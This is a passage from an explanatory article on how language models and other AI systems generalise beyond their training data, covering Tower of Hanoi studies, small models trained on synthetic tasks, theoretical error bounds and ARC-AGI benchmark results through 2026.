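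Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move apparently rose with the number of discs, although the rule for choosing a move stayed the same. With ten discs, its first mistake often came around move 100, which suggests an accuracy of about 99% per move. At that accuracy, it would have solved only 73% of the five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 discs, its first mistake came before move 50. Checking may explain some of the difference, since a model can easily write out 31 moves in its chain of thought and review them.

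### A missing algorithm or imperfect execution?

The models that Lawsen tested could write a correct program, so they had the algorithm in some form. Apple found that explaining the solution in the prompt didn't help, which also suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, not working out how to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, but consider this more worrying than a failure to find the solution, since following instructions ought to be easier.

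Their second example is weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the standard recursive solution, which fixes every move, but the Checker Jumping prompt contained a brute-force search that tries the possible moves in turn and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that followed this search faithfully could need far more steps than the solution has moves, so its failure to help is not surprising.

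Gemini also showed signs of poor planning when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of it take turns proposing moves. The pair began to struggle at only four discs, and in most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. A player who knew the strategy and made occasional slips would not do that. Continuing from the middle of a puzzle requires knowing where the current move fits into the plan, and Gemini often seemed to lose track of this.

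A better experiment would measure separately how well a model chooses moves and how well it tracks the position. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and has it write down each move and the resulting position. This shows whether the model chose a wrong move from a correctly recorded position, or made a correct move and then recorded the wrong position.

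*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) takes another precaution. Its prompt gives a rule for working out each move from the move's number, but numbers the ten discs in a scrambled order and asks only for the first 30 moves. The scrambled order means a model can't simply copy a solution from memory, and the short sequence gives it few chances to slip, so a model that still fails probably can't apply the rule.

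A single error usually ruins the rest of the answer. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc puzzle and then an invalid one, putting disc 5 on top of disc 3. After 40 more invalid moves, it wrote that all the discs had reached the third peg.

### Is a bigger puzzle a distribution shift?

The three-disc and ten-disc prompts differ by little more than a number. The rules, pegs and method are the same, so it may seem odd to call the larger puzzle out-of-distribution.

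Samiei and colleagues call this case complexity OOD. As with their Roman numerals, the simplest solution is more complex than any in the training data. Complexity differs from input length, since a short logic puzzle may need far more reasoning than a long row of identical letters. Complexity OOD also differs from the compositional tests described earlier, such as SCAN's "jump" split, in which the new combinations can be quite short.

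Tower of Hanoi shows that the definition depends on how we measure complexity. If we count steps, a puzzle with ten discs is about 146 times as complex as one with three (1,023 moves instead of 7). Samiei and colleagues' formal definition instead uses the length of the shortest program that produces the solution. By that measure, the two puzzles are almost equally complex, because one short program solves both. The bigger puzzle should therefore not be unfamiliar to a model that has learned the program, although it takes more steps to solve.

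We also don't know which solutions the models had seen in training. Websites often print the solution for three discs, and some may well print it for eight. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that training data explain why Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, which is rarer on the web.

A more practical test is whether the error rate per move rises as the puzzle grows. If it stays the same, the model fails on bigger puzzles only because they take more moves. If it rises, each move has become harder, as we would expect from a distribution shift. By this test, a shift isn't needed to explain DeepSeek-R1's failure at nine discs, but Claude's results suggest that one occurred. The likely cause is the growing list of earlier moves that the model has to keep track of, rather than the discs themselves.

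### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It describes a system called MAKER that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap language model without extended reasoning.

MAKER has the model make only one move per request. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The error rate for single moves hardly changed as the team added discs. So the models could choose a move about as reliably in a huge puzzle as in a small one, as long as they did not have to keep track of all the earlier moves.

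An error rate of about 1 in 1,000 would still be hopeless over a million moves. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times, and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of accepting the right one is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, so the full solution should be correct about 99.9% of the time. With k = 2, it would be correct only about 35% of the time.

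The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is not quite true, since one of the million moves needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also throws away answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to produce such answers. This reduced the number of moves on which the model made a mistake twice in a row.

The result shows that a system can solve a task reliably even when its individual steps are unreliable. But people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software passed the position from one request to the next. GPT-3 had similar help when it solved SCAN. The hard part of most long tasks is working out the steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether models can do that.

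### The robots at Tufts

Marcus considers the robot experiment at Tufts University, described earlier, a vindication of the Apple study. The experiment, reported in *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), compared a neurosymbolic system with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a simulated robot arm that had to solve Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks instead of discs. With three blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two versions of π0. With four blocks, the rates were 78% for the neurosymbolic system and zero for π0.

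The neurosymbolic system derived symbolic rules from 50 human-labeled demonstrations of picking up a block and putting it down. A conventional planning program then used the rules to find a solution, and small neural networks carried out each movement. π0 was trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions with three blocks. Training took more than a day and a half for π0 and 34 minutes for the neurosymbolic system, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*.

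This is an impressive result for the neurosymbolic system but not a clean test of whether π0 can plan. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the rules from the demonstrations. The other received a correct plan, one instruction at a time, and it failed with four blocks as well. Its failure must have come from carrying out the movements, because it didn't have to plan.

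Compounding errors explain part of the drop. The puzzle takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. A success rate of 34% over 7 moves means about 86% per move, which would give only 10% over 15 moves. The same calculation predicts 90% for the neurosymbolic system with four blocks, and it also did somewhat worse than predicted. Marcus wrote that models like π0 work fine on small versions of the puzzle and break down on larger ones, but a 34% success rate on the smallest version is poor. He acknowledges that the neurosymbolic system was built for this purpose.

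An earlier paper on the same approach, *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), found that other learning methods could not solve Tower of Hanoi even after 500 complete demonstrations. A few more examples would therefore probably not have been enough for π0 to succeed.

But a newer system does better. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a planner that learns from recordings of a robot arm moving discs. On a real puzzle with four discs, it achieved at least 99.6% "task progress", a measure that may give credit for unfinished solutions. It did so by combining moves it had observed separately. Both this system and the one at Tufts plan before acting, using what they learned from demonstrations. The advantage over π0 may therefore come more from planning than from any hand-written rules.

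### Newer models

Utsho and colleagues repeated the Apple approach in 2026 with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy still fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and models that did better on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily do better on another. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

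*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an AI Alignment Forum critique of the Apple study, warned that researchers had often reported limits of language models that larger models then mostly overcame. Even a modest improvement would have a large effect on Tower of Hanoi results. A model that makes one mistake in 10,000 moves instead of one in 1,000 can handle about three more discs with the same chance of success, because three more discs require about eight times as many moves.

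Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple study with reasoning models reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards. The two results can be reconciled because the tasks are hard in different ways. An olympiad problem requires the solver to find an idea, but the finished proof may fit on a page or two, and a model can abandon a bad attempt and start again. Tower of Hanoi needs no new idea, but an answer for ten discs has to contain 1,023 moves without a mistake.

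## Small models trained on fully known data

Outsiders could not tell whether a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi was out-of-distribution for the models in the Apple study. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model from scratch on examples they have generated, so that they know exactly what is in the training data. The disadvantage is that such models are usually small and trained on narrow data.

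A compromise is to train an existing model further on known examples. A test can then be new relative to those examples, but the original training data may have included something similar.

### A model that solves hard puzzles but not easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random starting boards and had an ordinary program solve each one. He wrote each solution as a line of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop at the end. The GPT's only training was to predict the next symbol in these lines.

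The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It made exactly the same moves as the program on 2,996 of 3,000 boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are over ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

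The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training data probably contained none. Like the overturned lorry, such boards were within the support of the training distribution but too rare for the model to learn from. Every training solution did end with nearly solved positions, but they always came after a long list of moves.

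The correct solution is a single move, so this failure can't be explained by an accumulation of small errors, as many of the failures on Tower of Hanoi could be.

### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, applied the same approach to chains of thought. Zhao and colleagues published the study in the conference series *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026. Their models worked with short strings of letters, usually four, and two operations:

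- Rotate: replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z.
- Shift: move the first letter to the end.

Each question contains a string and two commands. The model has to write the string that results from the first command, and then the final answer. The commands appear as arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn their meanings from examples.

For the string HUSP and the commands "rotate, shift", the correct chain is HUSP → UHFC → HFCU. For "rotate, rotate", it is HUSP → UHFC → HUSP, because rotating twice by 13 places restores the original letters.

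Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on "rotate, shift" and then gave it HUSP with "rotate, rotate". It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but for the second it wrote HFCU, which is the correct result of shifting UHFC instead of rotating it.

The table shows how models did on combinations that were missing from their training data, although they had seen both commands.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string right | Final answer right |
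|---|---|---|---|
| All except "shift, shift" | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except "rotate, rotate" | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only "rotate, shift" | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Only "shift, rotate" | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

On combinations they had seen in training, the models got everything right.

Even the 0.01% is a coincidence, because rotating and shifting give the same result for a few strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so a model that uses the wrong operation still gets the right answer. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

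The perfect scores in the last two rows are also misleading. Rotating and then shifting gives the same answer as shifting and then rotating, so a model that ignored the new order and used the one it was trained on would still get the right answer, and checking only final answers wouldn't reveal the mistake. When Zhao and colleagues used reversal instead of rotation, the order changed the answer, and models trained on one order got no answers right in the other.

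The cause resembles that of Marcus's 1998 result. If "rotate, rotate" is missing from the training data, every training example that begins with "rotate" continues with "shift". The data then fit both the rule "carry out the second command" and the rule "after rotating, always shift". The models learned the second rule, which people would consider less natural.

Models also failed on unfamiliar lengths. Those trained only on four-letter strings got 0% right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, for example, one model answered with only four letters. Models trained on questions with two commands also failed on questions with one or three. Models did better on new string lengths when the researchers cut the training text into segments in a way that exposed the models to a range of lengths.

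Some of the other tests were unfair. In several, one of the commands had never appeared in training, so nothing in the data showed what it meant. The models scored 0%, and no learner could have done better. In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. If an unknown symbol replaces a letter, the right answer is unclear. The tests with familiar commands in new combinations are much better evidence.

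### What a few new examples change

The models recovered quickly when Zhao and colleagues trained them further on about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples of the missing combination. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it is roughly 70 examples.

Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, because developers would need new examples for every new failure. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from the training data. But 70 examples could not have taught a model the answers for the other 456,900 strings. It must have reused the operations it had already learned, and had lacked evidence that one "rotate" can follow another. The networks tested on SCAN also improved after a few examples of the missing combinations, though more gradually.

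The patch worked less well for unfamiliar strings. After further training on some new strings, models could handle others that were very similar, but the benefit disappeared once a string differed from the new training strings in about three places.

### Further training in mathematics

Letter strings are a long way from the problems that reasoning models are built for. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, ran comparable tests in mathematics. They wrote 40 templates from which a program can generate problems and their answers. Then they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an existing language model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 1,000 problems at a time. They tested it on three kinds of new problem:

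| Test | Example of training | Example of test |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions | Count the rectangles in an eight-sided figure | Count the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure |
| Combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| New strategies | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters |

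The last training example can be solved by going through the cases one at a time. The test problem is much easier to solve by counting every possible word and subtracting the forbidden ones. Three letters make 3^n words of length n. Only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout are forbidden, because they use more than n − 1 copies of it, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

In a summary of *OMEGA*, co-author Dziri (2025) reports that training raised accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points on problems of familiar difficulty and 19 points on harder ones. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on familiar problems and reached 83% on harder ones. But on the hardest problems about common divisors, accuracy stayed at 3% even when the training included every easier level.

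Combining skills was harder. Training raised accuracy on a problem about rotated polygons from 13% to 69%, for example, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills typically rose by less than 6 percentage points. For some pairs of closely related skills, it rose by 7.5 to 15 points.

On problems that required a new strategy, the trained model often scored 0%. On test problems about the rank of a matrix, the original model scored 70%, and further training lowered this by 30 points. The original model could evidently already use the strategy these problems required, and practising another method made it less likely to do so.

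Sun and colleagues knew only what they had added to Qwen's training, and the model had probably seen many polynomials before. Its successes are therefore weak evidence that it could handle something truly new. Its failures to combine skills are more striking, because the problems may have been more familiar than they looked.

### Do the gains reach other fields?

Companies train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and programming, but people use them for many other things. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests that covered mathematics, programming, and questions that depend on knowledge of subjects such as law, medicine and finance.

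On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Results were better in the trained fields for 13 of the 18 models. Training in mathematics improved results in programming, and vice versa, but models trained on either or both gained nothing on average in the knowledge questions.

These averages are rough because the models differed in many ways. One programming model's score also rose from 0.5% to 77% on a set of short programming exercises after very little training. It more likely learned to give its answers in a form the scoring software could read than learned to program so quickly.

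In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems, and one on 40,000 knowledge questions. The mathematics copy improved by 3.1 points in mathematics and got worse by 1.8 points elsewhere. It did better in programming, but its score on a finance test fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its score in law hardly changed, and in medicine it rose on one test and fell on another.

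The same mathematics training raised a different model's accuracy by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in the other fields. So the training does not always do harm elsewhere, but in both cases most of the benefit was in mathematics.

The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions, so training in the wrong field alone does not explain the decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that questions about law, medicine and finance have little in common, so practice with some does not help with others. The training questions may also have been a poor match for the tests.

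### Finding a path on larger maps

Models can sometimes handle inputs well outside their training data if they learn to write their reasoning in a suitable form. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, showed this with a simple game in which the player has to cross a square grid to reach a treasure without falling into a lake.

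They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images, on the same 1,000 maps, which ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 squares. In the version that worked best, the question listed the coordinates of the player, the treasure and the lakes. The copies differed in the reasoning they learned to write before giving their moves:

- Words: the model discusses which direction leads towards the treasure and whether a lake is in the way.
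- Coordinates: after each move, the model writes out the new position of the player, along with the treasure and the lakes.
- A* search: the model follows a standard path-finding algorithm, listing the squares it has explored and those it has still to explore.

For example, suppose the player is at (2,1), in the bottom row of a 3×3 map, the treasure is at (0,1), and a lake lies between them at (1,1). In words, the model would write that the way up is blocked and that it will go left. With coordinates, it would also write that the player is now at (2,0).

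The researchers then tested the models on maps from 7×7 to 10×10, with the player and the treasure farther apart than on any training map.

| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy on familiar sizes | Accuracy on larger maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% |
| Words | 91% | 9% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 75% |
| Coordinates and words | 95% | 83% |
| A* search | 98% | 74% |

On maps of familiar sizes, the five models perform similarly. On larger maps, the best is about twelve times as accurate as the one without reasoning. With the same training maps, a chain of thought helped only when it included the player's position. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that writing down the position helps the model keep track of its progress, while the words help it choose the next move.

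Training on every shortest solution to each map, instead of just one, raised accuracy on the larger maps further, from 83% to 91%. The format of the question also mattered. A model that received the maps as pictures and reasoned in words got 80% right on familiar sizes but only 3% on the larger maps.

But the models had not learned to find a path on every map. Most training maps had fairly direct solutions, and the models did badly when the shortest path required detours. Even with A* search, accuracy on larger maps was 48% when the path required moves in three directions, 17% when it required all four, and 1% when it required eight turns. Even on small maps, accuracy on four-direction paths was only 52%. A* search always finds a path if there is one, so the model must have made mistakes executing it.

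As in the letter experiments, new examples helped. Training on another 1,000 maps that required all four directions raised accuracy on larger maps of this kind from 17% to 55%.

### When a chain of thought helps, in theory

Two theoretical papers from 2026 help explain why some of these models generalised and others did not. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model that has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10, and add. The question 7 × 26 is outside its training support, but a chain of thought can turn it into four questions of familiar kinds:

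7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182

They show that the expected error is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if every earlier step were right. A chain of thought helps by reducing this part, which is small if the last question resembles the training data. The second is the extra error caused by earlier mistakes changing the last question. For example, if the model computes 7 × 2 as 16, it will go on to add 160 and 42 and answer 202, which is 20 too high.

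Without further assumptions, this extra error has no upper limit, even if each of the model's answers is nearly right. The error can be limited only if small changes in one step cause limited changes in the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in that case, the limit on the error stays bounded, grows linearly, or grows exponentially as the number of steps increases.

A simple calculation shows where these three cases come from. Suppose that each step adds an error e and multiplies the error it inherits by a. After ten steps, the total is

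e · (1 + a + a² + … + a⁹)

This is about 2e if a is ½, 10e if a is 1, and 1,023e if a is 2. The error in a long chain of thought therefore stays small if later steps reduce earlier errors, but grows rapidly if they magnify them.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has practised every step of a task but never the whole task. For example, it has translated English into French and French into German, and now has to translate English into German. They prove that

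R(whole task) ≤ C · k · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here R₁ to R_T are the expected losses on the T separate steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes per step, and C is a constant that does not depend on T. A model that is good at every step will therefore be good at the whole task, as long as there aren't too many steps. The paper also constructs a task in which the error grows in proportion to the sum, so no general argument can remove this limit.

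The result assumes that the steps in the new task are like the steps in training. If they are not, each step adds another term to the bound to measure how much the new steps differ from those in training.

This helps explain the failures with letter strings. A language model's input at each step is all the text so far, including both commands and the original string. The models had practised rotating as a second step after a shift, but not after another rotation, so the second step of "rotate, rotate" gave them an unfamiliar input. If they had practised single steps, with only the current string and the next command as input, "rotate, rotate" would have contained nothing new. MAKER, the system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, simplified its prompts in a similar way.

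Liang and colleagues tested their theory with operations on short sequences and with the school math word problems in GSM8K. Models trained on intermediate steps could handle longer combinations than any in their training data, unlike models trained only on final answers. For this to work, the models had to record the current state explicitly after each step, which is consistent with the grid map results.

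Zhao and colleagues also offer a bound, but it is less useful. It increases with the total variation distance between the training and test data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of examples. For a combination that could never appear in training, this distance is 1, its maximum. The bound on the expected loss is then at least twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't limit the loss at all. It also can't be used to distinguish the letter combinations, on which the models failed, from the larger maps, on which some succeeded.

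None of these bounds covers everything that can go wrong in a long chain of thought. Dziri reports that about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on OMEGA problems contained the right answer before the model abandoned it.

### Would larger models do better?

All of these models are small by current standards. Larger models may acquire abilities that small ones lack, so the results may be weak evidence about the systems people use.

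The researchers' main reply is that they found similar results at several sizes:

| Finding | Sizes tested (parameters) | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail on new combinations and lengths of letter strings | 62,000 to 3 billion from scratch; 8 and 14 billion with further training | Same pattern at every size |
| Gains from reinforcement learning mostly stay in familiar fields | 1.5 to 32 billion | No clear trend |
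| Models that write out an A* search can handle larger maps | 0.8, 2, 4 and 7 billion | Found at every size, and stronger in the larger of three related models |
| Reinforcement learning helps more with harder versions than with combined skills or new strategies | 7 billion | Tested at one size only |
| A model solves hard sliding puzzles but not the easiest | One small model | No comparison reported |

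The evidence is strongest for letter strings. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) on about 3 million examples of the letter task (24,000 rounds of 128). On new combinations, Llama 3 then got 8.5% right and Qwen3 got 0.01%. So much practice at one narrow task may have made the models less flexible. We can't tell from this result how the original Qwen3 would have done if someone had explained the two commands.

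Narrow training also had this effect outside the matrix problems, on one of the newer Qwen3.5 models that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. Before any further training, the version with 2 billion parameters solved 78% of the larger maps with distant treasures. After training on smaller maps with coordinates, it solved 61%, and with coordinates and words, 50%. Only A* search and training on several solutions per map gave better results than no further training.

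Larger models did handle unfamiliar inputs better in some of the map experiments. When the researchers kept every map at 10×10 and increased only the distance to the treasure, the Qwen3.5 models using A* search got 47% right with 0.8 billion parameters, 76% with 2 billion and 89% with 4 billion.

The reply also addresses only part of the objection. In the letter experiments, the researchers made the models larger but kept the training data narrow. The companies that build the leading models have increased both the size of the models and the variety of the data. A model trained on thousands of kinds of instruction has seen plenty of evidence that a second command keeps its usual meaning, whatever came before it. Lake and Baroni's network, which learned to combine new words by practising on many different tasks, was also small. This suggests variety in the training data may matter more than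 model size.

But variety also makes the experiments hard to extend, because it is harder to show that a test is unlike anything in the training data. Models with public training data, such as Olmo 3, only partly solve this problem.

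## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar

Another way to test models on unfamiliar problems is to invent the problems and keep them secret. The software engineer François Chollet took this approach in 2019 with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which later became ARC-AGI. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. By this definition, a program that beats every human Go player may not be very intelligent, because it may have needed millions of practice games to learn to play that well.

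The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests. It added a harder set of puzzles in 2025 and a set of video games in 2026. It tries to make each version easy for people but hard for AI.

### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI contains a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

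Suppose the first grid in each pair has four rows and four columns, and its cells are red, blue, yellow or green, except for a few black ones. In the second grid, the black cells are coloured in so that every row and column contains all four colours. If a row of the new grid is red, blue, black and yellow, the black cell must become green. Nobody tells the solver this rule, and the next puzzle has a different one.

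A few examples are always consistent with many rules, as with Marcus's even numbers, so the test works only if the solver prefers the same rules as people. Chollet therefore built the puzzles from "core knowledge" that children acquire by about age four, such as simple counting and the idea of an object. Developers can use a public set of puzzles to teach a model these ideas and the format, but the official scores come from puzzles that the foundation does not publish.

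### From near zero to saturation

Ordinary language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Specialised programs did better. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the games, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in 2024, 53.5%, came from test-time training, in which a program trains the network further on the examples in each test puzzle before answering. A later system, CompressARC, used only this kind of training. It started a tiny network from random values for each puzzle and solved 20% of an evaluation set. Test-time training gets around distribution shift by making the test puzzle part of the training data.

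In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote in an announcement quoted by Willison (2024) that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. He noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% late that year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on the original puzzles.

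### Signs that the models had practised

The designers soon suspected that these scores were partly due to training on similar puzzles. The test software gives a model each grid as a table of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, using the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training data must have contained a lot of ARC material.

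They also explained how a company could prepare a model without seeing the private puzzles. It could have the model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a private one would probably resemble something the model had practised. They believe the first two versions have been affected this way, but could not tell whether anyone did it on purpose or how much it raised scores. The colour code doesn't show how much it raised scores, because the code appears wherever people discuss these puzzles online, and a model could learn it there without practising on any.

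In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded more broadly that reasoning models work reliably in fields where the training data cover the subject well enough and a program can check the answers. They called it strange that the models' reasoning depends on knowledge in this way, because in their view human reasoning does not.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. It consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The player is told which controls are available and that the aim is to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

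In the public game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. The goal is to copy a small picture shown in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. For each completed level,

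level score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI used and *h* is the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last is worth 6/21. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game but finished no other levels would score about 5%.

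Originally, h was the number of actions the second-best person used on that level. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median among those who finished the level, because one lucky run could distort the baseline. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a poor result on another. ARC Prize estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. The changes may matter more for later models, since the baseline affects only levels that a model completes. Suppose the second-best person needed 20 actions and the median person 30. A model that also needed 30 would score 44% on the level under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

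The designers say that people can solve every game, by which they mean only that at least two people finished each one. People finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical person.

The count also doesn't include reasoning. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience of a game the model needs, not how much computation it uses.

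### Why the first models failed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, and Grok-4.20 scored 0.1%.

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used AI coding tools to look for patterns in 160 recordings of the two models, and checked the findings by hand. The two did no better than the earlier models. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed what both keys did, but it never worked out that it should use them to copy the picture.

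The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Models made a similar mistake with the riddles described earlier, when they looked for a trick because the question was worded like a riddle.

Winning a level could also mislead the models. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. Each new level is a small distribution shift, and the model's theory was a shortcut that worked only on the first level.

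### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
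| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | Private | Probably OpenAI's | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't specify in its list of results which harness produced GPT-6.2's score. It was probably OpenAI's, because ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is close to Astra's result with OpenAI's harness and far above its 62.7% with the standard one.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model to finish a whole game in ARC Prize's official tests. The foundation's analysis, quoted in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found that Sol almost always figured out how a game worked but failed when it had to turn this knowledge into a long plan.

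GPT-6 Astra could do both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's harness, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to win.

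One of Astra's symbolic notes to itself was "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. In the grid-map experiments described earlier, small models also did much better on larger maps when they wrote down the player's position after every move.

Astra was efficient in actions but expensive to run. Its run with the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

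### How much the harness contributed

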